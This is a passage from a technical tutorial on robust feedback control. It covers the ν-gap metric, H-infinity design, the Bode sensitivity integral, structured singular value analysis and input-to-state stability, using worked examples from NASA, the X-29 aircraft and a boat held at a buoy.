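Relative error is sometimes a poor measure of how much a change in the plant affects a feedback loop. Suppose that a flow carries the boat away from the buoy at a speed equal to a times its distance per second. The plant changes from 1/s to 1/(s − a), which has an unstable pole, meaning a value of s with positive real part at which the response is infinite. Without control, the boat drifts off exponentially. With a = 0.01, the loop hardly changes, since the boat closes its distance to the buoy at a rate of 0.99 instead of 1. Yet the difference between the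 two plants' responses grows without limit as the frequency approaches zero, and no stable Δ can describe the change in either of the two forms above.

Zames and El-Sakkary introduced the gap metric in 1980 to deal with such cases, and Vinnicombe later found a variant, the ν-gap, that is less conservative. At each frequency it compares

|P₁ − P₂| / (√(1 + |P₁|²) √(1 + |P₂|²)),

and the distance is the largest value over all frequencies. (A condition on how the responses wind around the origin must also hold; if it does not, the distance is 1.) Very large responses count as close to each other because feedback makes them behave alike. For the two boats the distance is a/√(1 + a²), or 0.01 when a = 0.01.

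The matching margin, b, is the smallest value over all frequencies of

|1 + PC| / (√(1 + |P|²) √(1 + |C|²)).

The reciprocal of b is the H-infinity norm of the closed loop from disturbances at the plant's input and output to the signals at the same two places. In his notes in Doyle's *40 years of robust control* (2014), Keith Glover suggests that b should be above 0.2 to 0.3. A value of 0.3 guarantees that the loop stays stable if the gain grows by a factor of up to 1.86 or the phase changes by up to 35°.

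Vinnicombe's inequality limits how far the margin can fall when plant 2 replaces plant 1 and the controller stays the same:

arcsin b₂ ≥ arcsin b₁ − arcsin(distance between the plants).

For the original boat, b₁ = 0.707, whose arcsine is 45°. With a = 0.5, the distance is 0.447, whose arcsine is 26.6°. Subtracting leaves 18.4°, so b₂ is at least sin 18.4° = 0.316. Calculating b₂ directly gives the same number, so the bound is exact here. At a = 1, the arcsine of the distance is also 45°, so the guarantee ends. The flow then exactly cancels the controller's effort, and the boat stays wherever it is put.

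Glover's notes compare the plants 1/(s² + 1) and (1 − 0.5s)/(s² + 1.5), which are 0.463 apart. The best controller for the first plant achieves b = 0.556, so the inequality guarantees that b is at least 0.107 when the same controller is used on the second. The second loop remains stable, but its oscillations die away less than half as fast as the first's.

A slightly weaker inequality, b₂ ≥ b₁ − distance, is easier to read. The margin falls by at most the distance between the plants, which is a proportional guarantee. But the bound on disturbance amplification, 1/b, rises ever faster as b approaches zero. For the boat, it rises from 1.4 to 3.2 at a = 0.5 and to infinity at a = 1. An error in implementing the controller likewise reduces the margin by at most the distance between the intended controller and the real one. Papageorgiou and Lanzon (2006) also bound the loss of performance by a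 distance between systems and give a procedure for computing it.

### Designing for the worst case

The analysis so far has taken the controller as given. H-infinity synthesis searches for the controller that minimises the H-infinity norm of a chosen closed-loop transfer function. George Zames posed the problem in 1981, with a weighted sensitivity as that function. An H-infinity controller minimises the worst case over all disturbances of a given energy, rather than the average over random noise that the LQG controller of the previous section minimises.

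The designer puts weights on every disturbance and every error that matters. Doyle's workshop notes give the example of a fighter pilot who can move the stick up to three inches, at frequencies up to about 2 Hz, so the weight on the pilot's command is 3 for slow signals and falls off above 2 Hz. Other weights describe gusts and sensor noise, or penalise large movements of the control surfaces.

In 1989 Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis reduced the search to a routine calculation. Under mild technical conditions, a controller that keeps the norm below a limit γ exists exactly when two matrix Riccati equations have suitable solutions whose product is small enough compared with γ². A computer lowers γ until this test fails. The resulting controller estimates the plant's state, as a Kalman filter does, but assumes that the worst disturbance is acting on the plant.

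The calculation also shows when a specification is too demanding. For the plant 10(1 − s)/((s + 1)(s² + 1)), the largest b any controller can achieve is 0.0975, far below the recommended range. Glover recommends specifying a slower loop.

Some limits follow from the plant alone. If the plant has an unstable pole p and the loop contains a delay of τ seconds, ‖T‖∞ is at least e^(pτ) for every controller. Doyle illustrates this with a person balancing a stick by eye with a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds. If all the mass is at the top, p is the square root of gravity divided by length. ‖T‖∞ is then at least 2.6 for a one-metre stick and at least 8.2 for a 20-centimetre stick. By the small-gain theorem, no controller can keep the short stick stable under every relative model error of up to 13% at each frequency.

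### The Bode integral

Even without a delay, feedback cannot reduce sensitivity everywhere. If L falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequency, every stable loop satisfies

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles of L),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. Where |S| is below 1 and feedback helps, the logarithm is negative. If L has no unstable poles the total is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies brings an equal area of amplification at others. With unstable poles, the amplification has to outweigh the improvement. The idealised boat escapes because its L falls only as 1/ω, but a real thruster with its own lag would not.

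Designers cannot rely on spreading slight, mostly harmless amplification over a huge range of frequencies, because L would have to follow a precise curve at frequencies where nobody knows the plant well (Stein, 2003). All the useful shaping has to happen below some available bandwidth. Suppose that a loop with no unstable poles must cut disturbances tenfold up to 1 rad/s. If it can spread the resulting amplification evenly from 1 to 10 rad/s, it amplifies disturbances in that range by a factor of 1.3. If it has only the range from 1 to 3 rad/s, the factor is 3.2.

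Stein applied the integral to the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. For a sensitivity that rises up to a frequency Ω₁ and then stays flat up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ, the integral gives

peak of |S| = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ).

With an unstable pole of 6 rad/s, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, the peak is about 1.7. A realisable loop of this shape had a phase margin of 35°, short of the 45° that military specifications required. Several design teams had searched for a better controller and argued over why they could not find one. The aircraft eventually flew under a relaxed specification. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole.

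*Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) checks this analysis against detailed models of the X-29. In one model, adding sensors and filters, and then a compensating network, changed the shape of |S|, but the integral stayed at 9.587, exactly π times the unstable pole. The formula for the peak was less accurate. For a flight condition with a pole of about 5.1 rad/s, it gives a peak of 1.6 when Stein's values are used for the other parameters, but the peak in the models is 2.7 with the normal control system and 2.0 with the backup.

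The formula is imprecise partly because the available bandwidth depends on the compensating network as well as the hardware, whereas Stein had assumed it depended on the hardware alone. Grauer found that the network raised the effective bandwidth from about 25 to 40 rad/s. When he applied the method to the X-59, a supersonic aircraft designed for a quieter sonic boom, estimates based on the hardware were too optimistic. He concludes that the formula helps explain why a design is difficult but is too imprecise to set its limits, and he prefers to compute margins from the full models.

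## Analysing several known sources of error with the structured singular value

The small-gain test in the previous section puts all the model error into one block Δ, which may mix a system's channels in any way. Engineers usually know more about the error, for example that two actuators may each be 10% off but neither responds to the other's command. Because the test also allows for errors that cannot occur, it can give a much smaller margin than the system has. The structured singular value, written μ, gives the margin against only errors with the known structure.

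### An error that may not exist

NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value* (2025) starts with a plant that has two inputs, v₁ and v₂, and two outputs:

dx₁/dt = v₁ + 10v₂

dx₂/dt = v₂.

The second input strongly affects the first output, but the first input has no effect on the second. The controller commands u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₂, and nominally each input equals its command. If each channel has its own gain error, x₂ still decays by itself and x₁ then decays too, so the loop is stable for every pair of positive gains. NASA gives the joint disk margin as 1.996, close to the maximum of 2.

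Now suppose that a fraction ε of the first command leaks into the second input, so that v₂ = u₂ + εu₁. The roots that govern the motion then satisfy

s² + (2 + 10ε)s + 1 = 0,

and the damping disappears at ε = −0.2. The leak completes a loop that the nominal system does not have. A displacement in x₁ changes u₁, which now reaches the second input, and that input acts on x₁ with ten times the strength. When Δ may be any matrix, NASA finds a margin of 0.196, and the destabilising error again works by coupling the first input to the second output.

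The figures 0.196 and 1.996 are on different scales, the first for a relative error and the second for the symmetric disk. On the relative-error scale, the margin for separate channel errors is 1, which corresponds to the complete failure of a channel. Allowing cross-coupling therefore cuts the margin to about a fifth. The calculation can't establish which margin is relevant, and NASA leaves the engineer to decide whether the coupling is physically realistic. A misaligned thruster might cause it, but two separately wired heaters probably would not.

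### Separating the known from the unknown

To use the structure, an engineer first rearranges the model into a known part M and an uncertain part Δ. The matrix Δ is block-diagonal, meaning that its non-zero entries all lie in blocks along the diagonal, and each block holds one source of error. *The Complex Structured Singular Value* (Packard and Doyle, 1993) illustrates this with a mass-spring-damper system whose mass, damping and stiffness are all uncertain.

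The true stiffness is k(1 + wδ), where k is the nominal value, w is the largest relative error and δ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The spring force at displacement y is ky + wδky. The engineer treats ky as a signal that leaves the known system, passes through δ outside it, and returns as an extra force with weight w. Doing the same for the mass and the damping gives a known system with three extra inputs and three extra outputs, connected to a diagonal matrix Δ whose entries are the three unknown numbers.

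The method also works for larger systems. If several components have uncertain models, collecting the known parts into M and the unknown parts into Δ gives Δ one block per component. A parameter that appears several times in the equations needs several equal copies in Δ.

Dividing each error by its largest allowed value puts different quantities on the same scale. In one of NASA's exercises, the parameter a is −6 ± 4 and the parameter b is 3 ± 2. The system becomes unstable once a rises to −4.5 or b falls to 2. These changes are 37.5% and 50% of the largest allowed errors, so the stability margin is the smaller fraction, 0.375.

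### The definition of μ

With a single channel, a sine wave can circulate for ever when MΔ = 1. The matrix version of this condition is det(I − MΔ) = 0, where I is the identity matrix. It holds when some combination of signals returns unchanged after one trip around the loop. At each frequency, Packard and Doyle define

μ(M) = 1/(size of the smallest Δ with the given structure for which det(I − MΔ) = 0),

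and set μ to zero if there is no such Δ. The size of Δ is its largest amplification. If M is stable, the stability margin is

m = 1/(peak of μ over all frequencies).

The value of μ depends on the allowed structure as well as on M. If Δ is one full matrix, μ is the largest singular value of M, and the small-gain theorem gives the margin. If Δ multiplies every channel by the same unknown complex number, μ is the spectral radius, the magnitude of M's largest eigenvalue. For any other structure of complex blocks, μ lies between these two values, which can be far apart. For the crossfeed plant at 1 rad/s, they are 5.1 and 0.71.

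### Bounding μ from above and below

A sharper upper bound comes from rescaling the signals that pass between M and Δ, much like changing their units. Let D be an invertible matrix for which DΔ = ΔD for every Δ of the given structure. Replacing M with DMD⁻¹ leaves μ unchanged, because it does not change which Δ satisfy the determinant condition. It does change the largest singular value, which is still an upper bound on μ. The best bound of this kind is

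μ(M) ≤ the smallest value of σ(DMD⁻¹) over all allowed D,

where σ is the largest singular value.

For separate errors in the crossfeed plant, D can be diagonal with entries d and 1. At 1 rad/s, the diagonal entries of M have magnitude 0.71 and the crossfeed entry has magnitude 5. The scaling multiplies the crossfeed entry by d and leaves the diagonal entries unchanged. The bound is 5.1 with d = 1, 1.0 with d = 0.1 and 0.73 with d = 0.01, and it approaches 0.71 as d shrinks. When this is repeated at every frequency, the bound peaks at 1, at zero frequency, so the margin is 1. If Δ may mix the channels, D cannot take this form and the bound at 1 rad/s stays at 5.1.

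The search for D is convex, so a computer cannot get stuck in a false minimum, as it can when searching for a lower bound on μ. Any Δ of the right structure that satisfies the determinant condition proves that μ is at least 1 divided by the size of Δ, so the task is to find a small one. Packard and Doyle describe a power iteration that multiplies one trial vector by M and another by the conjugate transpose of M, and after each multiplication readjusts the vectors block by block to fit the structure of Δ. If the vectors settle, they give a destabilising Δ, but sometimes they cycle instead, or settle on a value below μ. In benchmarks by the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, a power algorithm was the most efficient method for complex errors and for mixtures of real and complex ones.

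### What a gap between the bounds means

The upper bound on μ gives a size of error below which the loop is certainly stable. The lower bound comes with a specific error that destabilises the loop. For errors between that size and the size of the destabilising error, the bounds don't determine whether the loop is stable.

In an example with four separate complex errors, Packard and Doyle find an upper bound of 1, while an extensive search gives a μ of about 0.873. The guarantee therefore covers errors smaller than 1, but the smallest destabilising error found has size 1.15. A designer who relies on the upper bound gives up about 13% of the real margin.

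The lecture notes *μ Analysis and Synthesis* show that the scaling bound is guaranteed to equal μ when twice the number of repeated complex numbers plus the number of full blocks is at most 3, as with three full blocks. Beyond that limit, Packard and Doyle construct cases in which the bound is almost 2.4 times μ. In practice, this upper bound is often close to the lower bound on μ. Engineers at Honeywell consistently found the two within a few percent of each other before anyone had proved much about the upper bound.

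No known method computes μ exactly and quickly for every problem. Braatz, Young and colleagues proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* that the problem is NP-hard when any of the errors are real numbers, such as masses or stiffnesses. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows whether that is possible. *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation* (1998) extended the result to complex errors. For real errors, no fast method can even approximate μ to a guaranteed accuracy unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly. These results concern the hardest cases, so the bounds on μ can still be close for a particular aircraft.

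μ also covers only unknown parts that stay the same over time. A parameter that varies during operation needs a stricter test, which for many variations uses a single D at all frequencies. Packard and Doyle note that the gap between the two tests can be arbitrarily large.

### A notch that must be in the right place

NASA's second example has a lightly damped vibration at 13 rad/s (damping ratio 0.01). One controller reduces its gain steeply above its bandwidth (roll-off). The other uses a notch filter to cancel the nominal vibration.

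| | Roll-off | Notch |
|---|---|---|
| Loop bandwidth | 1 rad/s | 2 rad/s |
| Phase margin | 55° | 65° |
| Largest safe gain factor | 5.54 | 2.31 |
| Stability margin for ±20% parameter errors | 3.17 | 0.19 |
| Parameter error tolerated | 63.4% | 3.7% |

The notch controller is faster and has the better phase margin. But if the true frequency is 12.5 rad/s and the damping ratio is 0.0097, the notch is at the wrong frequency and the loop oscillates indefinitely at 12.2 rad/s. The roll-off controller doesn't depend on the exact vibration frequency, because it responds weakly to all frequencies in that range.

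As in the previous section, the phase margin does not reveal the problem. The gain margin ranks the controllers correctly, but a value of 2.31 does not show that a 4% error in the parameters can cause instability. NASA also tried random parameter values within the 20% range, and some of them destabilised the notch loop. Such trials can't prove that no values in that range would destabilise the roll-off loop.

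### Turning performance into a stability test

A loop can be stable for every modelled error and still perform badly for some of them. Robust performance means that the loss stays below a chosen limit for all of those errors. The small-gain theorem, used in reverse, turns this requirement into a question about stability.

The boat from the first section shows how. Suppose that its thrust may be wrong by a fraction δ of size at most r, and that its displacement must stay below g times the current. Replace the current with a fictitious one proportional to the displacement, w = δₚx, where δₚ may have any size up to 1/g. The equation becomes

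dx/dt = −(1 − δ)x + δₚx.

If a real current could displace the boat by more than g times the current's size, some fictitious block of size 1/g or less would make this loop unstable. The loop is stable for all the allowed values when r + 1/g is less than 1, that is, when g exceeds 1/(1 − r). The first section found the same bound directly.

For a larger system, the engineer adds a full block Δₚ from the signal that measures the loss back to the disturbance, and computes μ for the enlarged Δ. Packard and Doyle prove that the two questions are equivalent. If the peak of μ is β, then the worst-case gain from the disturbance to the loss is at most β for all errors smaller than 1/β. For the boat, β is 2, so the gain is at most 2 for all thrust errors smaller than one half.

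### Drawing the degradation curve

One such calculation gives one point on a curve of worst-case gain against error size. The engineer finds other points by multiplying the modelled uncertainty by different factors and repeating the calculation. Packard and Doyle give an equivalent method, which changes the weight on the performance signal until μ reaches a chosen value. The resulting curve is a graded guarantee for model error, and its bound on the gain becomes infinite at the stability margin.

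NASA's third example provides points for such a curve. The plant has two channels and a vibration at 10 rad/s, give or take 10%. The two inputs also have separate relative errors of 10% and 20% at low frequencies, growing to 100% at 20 and 45 rad/s respectively. The loss is the peak of S, the largest amplification from the target to the tracking error.

| Multiple of the modelled uncertainty | Worst-case peak of S |
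|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 2.16 |
| about 2.21 | no bound |

Performance degrades well before the error is large enough to destabilise the loop. The stability margin is 2.21, so the error at its full modelled size is 45% of the way to instability, yet the peak has nearly doubled. If the designer had required a peak below 2, the loop would pass the test for robust stability but fail the test for robust performance.

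The upper bound guarantees that the peak is no more than 2.164 for all the modelled errors, and the lower bound comes with a particular plant whose peak is 2.160. NASA simulates that plant's response to a sudden change of target, which shows what the worst case looks like over time.

### Designing with μ: D-K iteration

Finding a controller that minimises μ is harder than computing μ for a given controller. The usual method, D-K iteration, alternates between two problems that a computer can solve. In NASA's *Robust Synthesis With DK Iteration* (2025), the first step ignores the structure of Δ and finds an H-infinity controller K. The second holds K fixed, finds the best scaling D at each of many frequencies, and fits a stable system to the results. The program then builds this D into the plant model, finds a new H-infinity controller, and repeats until μ stops improving. The result is not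 guaranteed to be the best controller, or even a local optimum, but NASA reports that the method works well on many engineering problems. The scalings also make the controller more complicated. In one example it had 80 states, which NASA could cut to 5 with similar performance.

NASA applies the method to a flexible rocket that is unstable without control and has a bending vibration at about 6 rad/s. An ordinary H-infinity controller cancels the vibration, as the notch did, and has a stability margin of 0.76 for a modelled error of about 3% in the vibration's frequency. D-K iteration raises this margin to 2.48. A slower-changing classical design has a margin of 15.9 against the same error, but its disk margin is 0.31, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary H-infinity controller.

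### When the margin itself is brittle

If all the uncertain quantities are real numbers, a tiny change in the model can make the computed margin jump. Barmish, Khargonekar and colleagues (1990), in *Robustness margin need not be a continuous function of the problem data*, showed this for systems with structured real errors.

A simple vibration shows how it can happen. Suppose that its motion satisfies s² + cs + 1 = 0, and that its damping c depends on one uncertain parameter δ:

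c = (1 − δ)²(3 − δ) + ε.

Here ε is a known constant. If ε is zero, the damping falls to zero at δ = 1 and then rises again, so the margin is 1. If ε is one millionth, the damping stays positive until δ passes 3, and the margin is 3. No engineer knows a damping coefficient that accurately. At δ = 1 the second system is only technically stable, because its vibration takes about 23 days to die down by 63%.

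With real δ, this loop can reach the edge of instability only at exactly 1 rad/s, so a program that evaluates μ on a list of frequencies without this value finds μ = 0 at all of them and reports an unlimited margin. MathWorks notes that its margin routine avoids this error by not relying on such a list. But a correct calculation for the wrong ε would still give a misleading answer.

The usual remedy is to add a small complex error to each real parameter, to represent fast dynamics that the model leaves out. In the example, δ = 1 + 0.0007j removes the damping even when ε is one millionth, so a complex error of less than 0.1% brings the margin back to about 1. Packard and Doyle report that, under mild assumptions, μ varies continuously once the problem contains some complex uncertainty. Tests of robust performance already include complex uncertainty, because their fictitious block is complex.

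*Getting Reliable Estimates of Robustness Margins* recommends recalculating the margin with a few percent of unmodelled dynamics included and comparing it with the original. A large drop shows that the original margin was very sensitive to the uncertainty model, and the engineer should then rely on the lower value.

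## Proving input-to-state stability and extracting its gain

Gain and phase margins, the H-infinity norm and μ all apply to linear models. Many machines are noticeably nonlinear once they move far enough from rest, and a nonlinear system that is stable when undisturbed can still diverge when disturbed. Input-to-state stability (ISS) extends guarantees graded by the size of the disturbance to nonlinear systems.

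### The gain of a linear system

Suppose that a linear system has several states and obeys dx/dt = Ax + Bw, where w is the disturbance and A and B are matrices. If the undisturbed system is stable, then

|x(t)| ≤ ‖e^(tA)‖ · |x(0)| + γ · max |w|, with γ = ‖B‖ ∫ ‖e^(sA)‖ ds,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This is the explicit formula of Sontag's that the first section mentioned. The matrix e^(sA) carries a displacement forward by s seconds, and ‖ ‖ denotes a matrix's largest amplification. The integral adds up what can remain of every past push. For the boat, e^(−s) integrates to 1.

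The gain can be large even if every state decays quickly. With its nominal controller, the crossfeed plant of the previous section obeys dx₁/dt = −x₁ − 10x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂. An initial displacement can grow 3.7-fold before it fades. For disturbances that act directly on the two states, the formula gives a gain of 10.2. The worst constant disturbance displaces the state by 10.1 times the disturbance's size, so the formula is only about 1% too high here.

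### Stable until something pushes

For a linear system, stability without disturbances guarantees a finite gain. Sontag, in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, shows how this fails for the nonlinear system

dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)w.

When w is zero, the system ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)w reduces to ẋ = −x, and the state decays to zero. When w = 1, the right side is positive for every x, and a state that starts at zero reaches infinity in about 2.4 seconds. The state can also grow without limit while the disturbance shrinks to zero. For example, if w = 1/√(2t + 2) and x starts at √2, then x(t) = √(2t + 2).

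A common design method can produce this system. Suppose that the plant is dx/dt = x + (x² + 1)u. The control law u = −2x/(x² + 1) cancels the nonlinear factor and leaves dx/dt = −x, but the plant still multiplies any actuator error w by x² + 1. Sontag's remedy is to add −x to the control law, which gives

dx/dt = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)w.

Whenever |x| is at least |w|, the restoring terms now exceed the disturbance term by at least |x|. Therefore |x| settles at or below the largest value of |w|, as it does for the boat.

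Sontag proved in 1989 that a repair of this kind exists for every stabilisable plant whose motion depends linearly on the control, if the disturbance adds to the control signal. Sensor errors are harder to handle. In his earlier survey, Sontag lists designing controllers that are ISS with respect to measurement errors among the main open problems, and cites a counterexample by Freeman.

### The definition

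ISS replaces the constants in the linear bound with two kinds of comparison function:

- A function γ(r) is of class K if it is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. If it also grows without limit, it is of class K∞.
- A function β(r, t) is of class KL if it is of class K in r and, for each fixed r, decreases to zero as t grows.

A system is ISS if there are a β of class KL and a γ of class K∞ such that, for every starting point, every bounded disturbance and every later time,

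|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(max |w|).

The first term bounds the fading effect of the starting point, and the second bounds the effect of the disturbance according to its size. For the boat, β(r, t) = re^(−t) and γ(r) = r. An equivalent definition uses the larger of the two terms instead of their sum, usually with a different β and γ.

Sontag arrived at this form by requiring that stability not depend on the choice of coordinates. If someone records the boat's displacement as y = x³, the boat settles within |y| ≤ (max |w|)³. This change of coordinates turns the constant gain into a cubic function without changing how the boat moves. A definition that holds under every such change has to allow any increasing function as the gain.

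The survey *The ISS framework for time-delay systems* (2022) lists three practical consequences of input-to-state stability: a bounded disturbance produces a bounded state, a small disturbance produces a small steady-state error, and a disturbance that dies away produces a state that also dies away.

### Using an energy function to prove the bound

A Lyapunov function V(x) resembles an energy. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every undisturbed motion. Engineers can check that it falls by differentiating it, without solving the equations of motion. An ISS-Lyapunov function has to fall only when the state is large compared with the disturbance. Dashkovskiy, Efimov and Sontag (2011), in *Input to State Stability and Allied System Properties*, state the conditions as

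α₁(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(|x|), and

dV/dt ≤ −α₃(|x|) whenever |x| ≥ χ(|w|),

where α₁ and α₂ are of class K∞ and α₃ and χ are of class K.

The bound follows in three steps:

1. Suppose that |w| never exceeds c. V then falls whenever the state lies outside a ball of radius χ(c).
2. Inside that ball, V is at most α₂(χ(c)). Any state with a higher V lies outside the ball, so V falls until it reaches this level and cannot climb above it again.
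3. From then on, α₁(|x|) ≤ α₂(χ(c)), and so |x| ≤ α₁⁻¹(α₂(χ(c))).

The gain γ is therefore the combination of functions in the last step, and Dashkovskiy and colleagues point out that it generally differs from χ. If the contours of V are ellipses ten times as long as they are wide, γ is ten times χ, so quoting χ as the gain would understate it by a factor of ten.

Another version of the condition is dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + θ(|w|), with α and θ of class K∞. For the boat, V = x²/2 gives dV/dt = −x² + xw, which is at most −x²/2 + w²/2. V falls whenever |x| exceeds |w|, so the gain is 1. Sontag adds functions like V together to show that a chain of ISS systems is ISS, a result used in a later section.

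### What Sontag and Wang proved

Sontag and Yuan Wang proved in 1995 that a system is ISS if and only if it has an ISS-Lyapunov function. Their work, including Sontag and Wang (1996), in *New characterizations of input-to-state stability*, established that ISS is also equivalent to each of these conditions:

- The undisturbed system is stable near its resting point, and from every start the state eventually comes within γ(max |w|) of that point and stays there.
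- The undisturbed system is stable near its resting point, and every trajectory comes within some increasing function of max |w| at least once, even if nothing in the condition keeps it there.
- There is a margin ρ of class K∞ such that the system stays stable under every disturbance with |w| ≤ ρ(|x|), however that disturbance depends on the state and on time.

In the first condition, the time needed to come close may depend on the particular disturbance. Proving that this is enough was hard because ISS requires one β that works for every disturbance.

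The margin ρ relates outside signals to model error. The original boat has ρ(r) = 0.9r, so it can lose nine tenths of its thrust and still return to the buoy. For the boat with dx/dt = −x³ + w, ρ(r) must stay below r³, which is only 0.001 m/s at a distance of 0.1 m. In an earlier section, an unmodelled outward flow of 0.01x metres per second barely slowed the original boat's return. The same flow holds the cubic boat 0.1 m from the buoy.

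### From existence to a number

None of these equivalences gives the value of a gain. Sontag describes this as a deliberate choice to study whether gains exist rather than how large they are. The linear analogue would be checking only whether the H-infinity norm is finite. Boats with gains of 1 and one million are both ISS, but only the first is safe to station near rocks.

A usable guarantee requires a value for the gain, but the existence theorem does not supply a convenient V for computing it. *The Small-Gain Condition for Infinite Networks Modeled on ℓ^∞-Spaces* (2025) notes that constructing an ISS-Lyapunov function is not necessarily easier than proving ISS directly, especially for systems with many states.

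If a Lyapunov function for the undisturbed system is available, Grüne, in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*, shows how to extract a gain from it:

1. Scale V so that it is never smaller than |x|, and find the rate g(V) at which it falls without a disturbance.
2. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1. This is the share of the fall that the disturbance may cancel.
3. For each disturbance size, find how large V must be for the disturbance to cancel no more than that share. This value is γ(|w|).

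Whenever V is above γ(|w|), it still falls at a rate of at least (1 − λ)g(V). Since |x| is never larger than V, γ is a gain for the state as well.

For the boat, V = |x| falls at the rate |x|, and the current can raise it at a rate of at most |w|. The third step requires |w| ≤ λ|x|, so γ(r) = r/λ. The resulting bound is

|x(t)| ≤ the larger of e^(−(1−λ)t)|x(0)| and (max |w|)/λ.

| λ | Gain | Guaranteed decay rate per second |
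|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

A smaller gain comes with a slower guaranteed decay. Grüne finds the same tradeoff for every stable linear system, with a gain proportional to 1/λ and a decay rate proportional to 1 − λ. The boat's actual motion is the same in every row. The tradeoff arises because this bound takes the larger of two terms, and a boat in a steady current slows down as it nears its resting place. The bound in the first section adds the two terms and has both a gain of 1 and a decay rate of 1.

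Some systems, such as a metal rod with a temperature at every point, have infinitely many state variables. Hillebrecht and Unger (2026) show in *Estimation of the input-to-state stability gain functions from finite-dimensional approximations* that engineers can use approximations with finitely many state variables to compute gains for a class of such systems that are linear and controlled at their boundary. They test the method on a one-dimensional heat equation whose gains are known, and describe the result as a first step.

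### Graded but not proportional

For the cubic boat, V = |x| falls at the rate |x|³. Grüne chooses λ = 3/4, so the third step requires |w| ≤ (3/4)|x|³, and the gain is

γ(r) = (4r/3)^(1/3).

In a steady current the boat comes to rest at the cube root of w, so the computed bound is 10% too high however strong the current is. Dashkovskiy and colleagues use V = x²/2 for the same system and in effect let the disturbance cancel half of the fall in V. This gives (2r)^(1/3), which is 26% too high, so a computed gain depends on the proof as well as on the system.

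The guaranteed decay is less accurate. Grüne's bound allows 198 seconds for the cubic boat to return from 1 m to 0.1 m in still water, but the boat takes only about 50 seconds. The original boat makes the same return in 2.3 seconds.

In the first section, a current of 0.001 m/s moved the cubic boat by 100 times the disturbance in these units. At 0.000001 m/s the ratio is 10,000. No constant multiple of the disturbance can bound the displacement for all small currents, so the guarantee is graded but not proportional.

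ISS also allows losses that grow faster than the disturbance. Another of Grüne's examples, dx/dt = −x + w³/2, settles at w³/2 and has a computed gain of 2r³/3. Doubling the disturbance multiplies the loss by eight, but the guarantee holds for disturbances of every size.

Once the gain γ is known, its inverse provides a stability margin. Grüne's *Input–to–state dynamical stability and its Lyapunov function characterization* gives a theorem showing that if a state-dependent disturbance never exceeds the larger of γ⁻¹(|x|) and a constant k₀, the state settles within γ(k₀). For the cubic boat with the unmodelled flow of 0.01x, a k₀ of about 0.00115 is large enough, and the theorem gives a bound of 0.115 m, compared with a true displacement of 0.1 m.

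### Disturbances that do not last: integral ISS

Real actuators saturate, and *Input-to-State Stability of time-varying infinite-dimensional control systems* (2024) notes that systems with saturation are typically not ISS. The boat from the first section, with dx/dt = −arctan x + w, is an example. In a steady current w, it comes to rest at x = tan w only if w is below π/2, about 1.571 m/s. At 1.6 m/s it drifts outward forever at a speed of at least 0.029 m/s. The boat has no ISS gain, because such a gain must be finite for every disturbance size.

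A strong current that soon stops does much less harm. Integral ISS covers this case by replacing the largest disturbance with an accumulated total:

α(|x(t)|) ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + ∫ γ(|w(s)|) ds,

where α and γ are of class K∞ and the integral runs from 0 to t. The thruster always pushes this boat inward, so a simple bound of this type is that its distance never exceeds its starting distance plus the total drift of the current. In a surge of 3 m/s that lasts two seconds, a boat that starts at the buoy moves at most 6 m. It actually moves about 4 m and then returns.

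The bound becomes useless when a disturbance persists. A steady current of 0.15 m/s adds up to 540 m of drift in an hour, but the boat stays within about 0.15 m of the buoy.

Sontag's practical example is a robot arm that can rotate and extend, with a standard controller for following a target. Some bounded targets excite a resonance in which the motion grows without limit, so the controlled arm is not ISS. It is integral ISS, which helps explain why the controller works for many other targets.

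The Lyapunov condition for integral ISS is weaker than the one for ISS. In dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + θ(|w|), α only has to be positive away from zero, so it may level off or shrink as the state grows. Dashkovskiy and colleagues give the example dx/dt = −x/(x² + 1) + w, in which the pull toward zero is strongest at |x| = 1 and weakens beyond that. With a steady w of 0.1, a state that starts at zero settles at about 0.1, but a state that starts above about 9.9 keeps growing. Integral ISS allows this because the integral of a steady disturbance over time grows without limit.

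### Stating a range: local ISS

Local ISS keeps the original bound but requires it only for starting points and disturbances below stated limits. Every ISS system is integral ISS, and every integral ISS system is locally ISS. Dashkovskiy and colleagues illustrate the local version with

dx/dt = −x + x² + w, for |x(0)| < 1/2 and |w| < 1/4.

Within this range |x| stays below 1/2, so x² is less than |x|/2. Therefore |x| shrinks whenever it exceeds 2|w|, which gives a proportional guarantee with a gain of 2. At a constant w of 0.24 the state settles at 0.4, but at 0.3, which is outside the range, it goes from zero to infinity in about 12 seconds.

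The gain may depend on the range of disturbances the designer declares. For steady currents up to 1 m/s, the boat with limited thrust settles within 1.56 times the current. If the range extends to 1.5 m/s, the constant rises to 9.4. Either constant is misleading without its range, because no constant works for all currents up to 1.571 m/s.

### Letting old disturbances fade

The ISS bound depends on the largest disturbance so far, so one strong gust keeps it high forever. ISS does imply that the state returns to rest if the disturbance dies away, but Grüne objects that the bound gives no explicit rate. He therefore proposes input-to-state dynamical stability. Let φ(r, s) be what remains of a displacement r after s seconds. The bound is then the larger of

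- φ(σ(|x(0)|), t), the remnant of the starting point, where σ allows for overshoot; and
- the largest value of φ(γ(|w(τ)|), t − τ) over all past times τ.

One form of bound on the state treats each past disturbance w as a displacement of size γ(|w|) that has decayed since it occurred. Grüne proves that every ISS system satisfies such a bound, with a gain that need only be slightly larger than its ISS gain.

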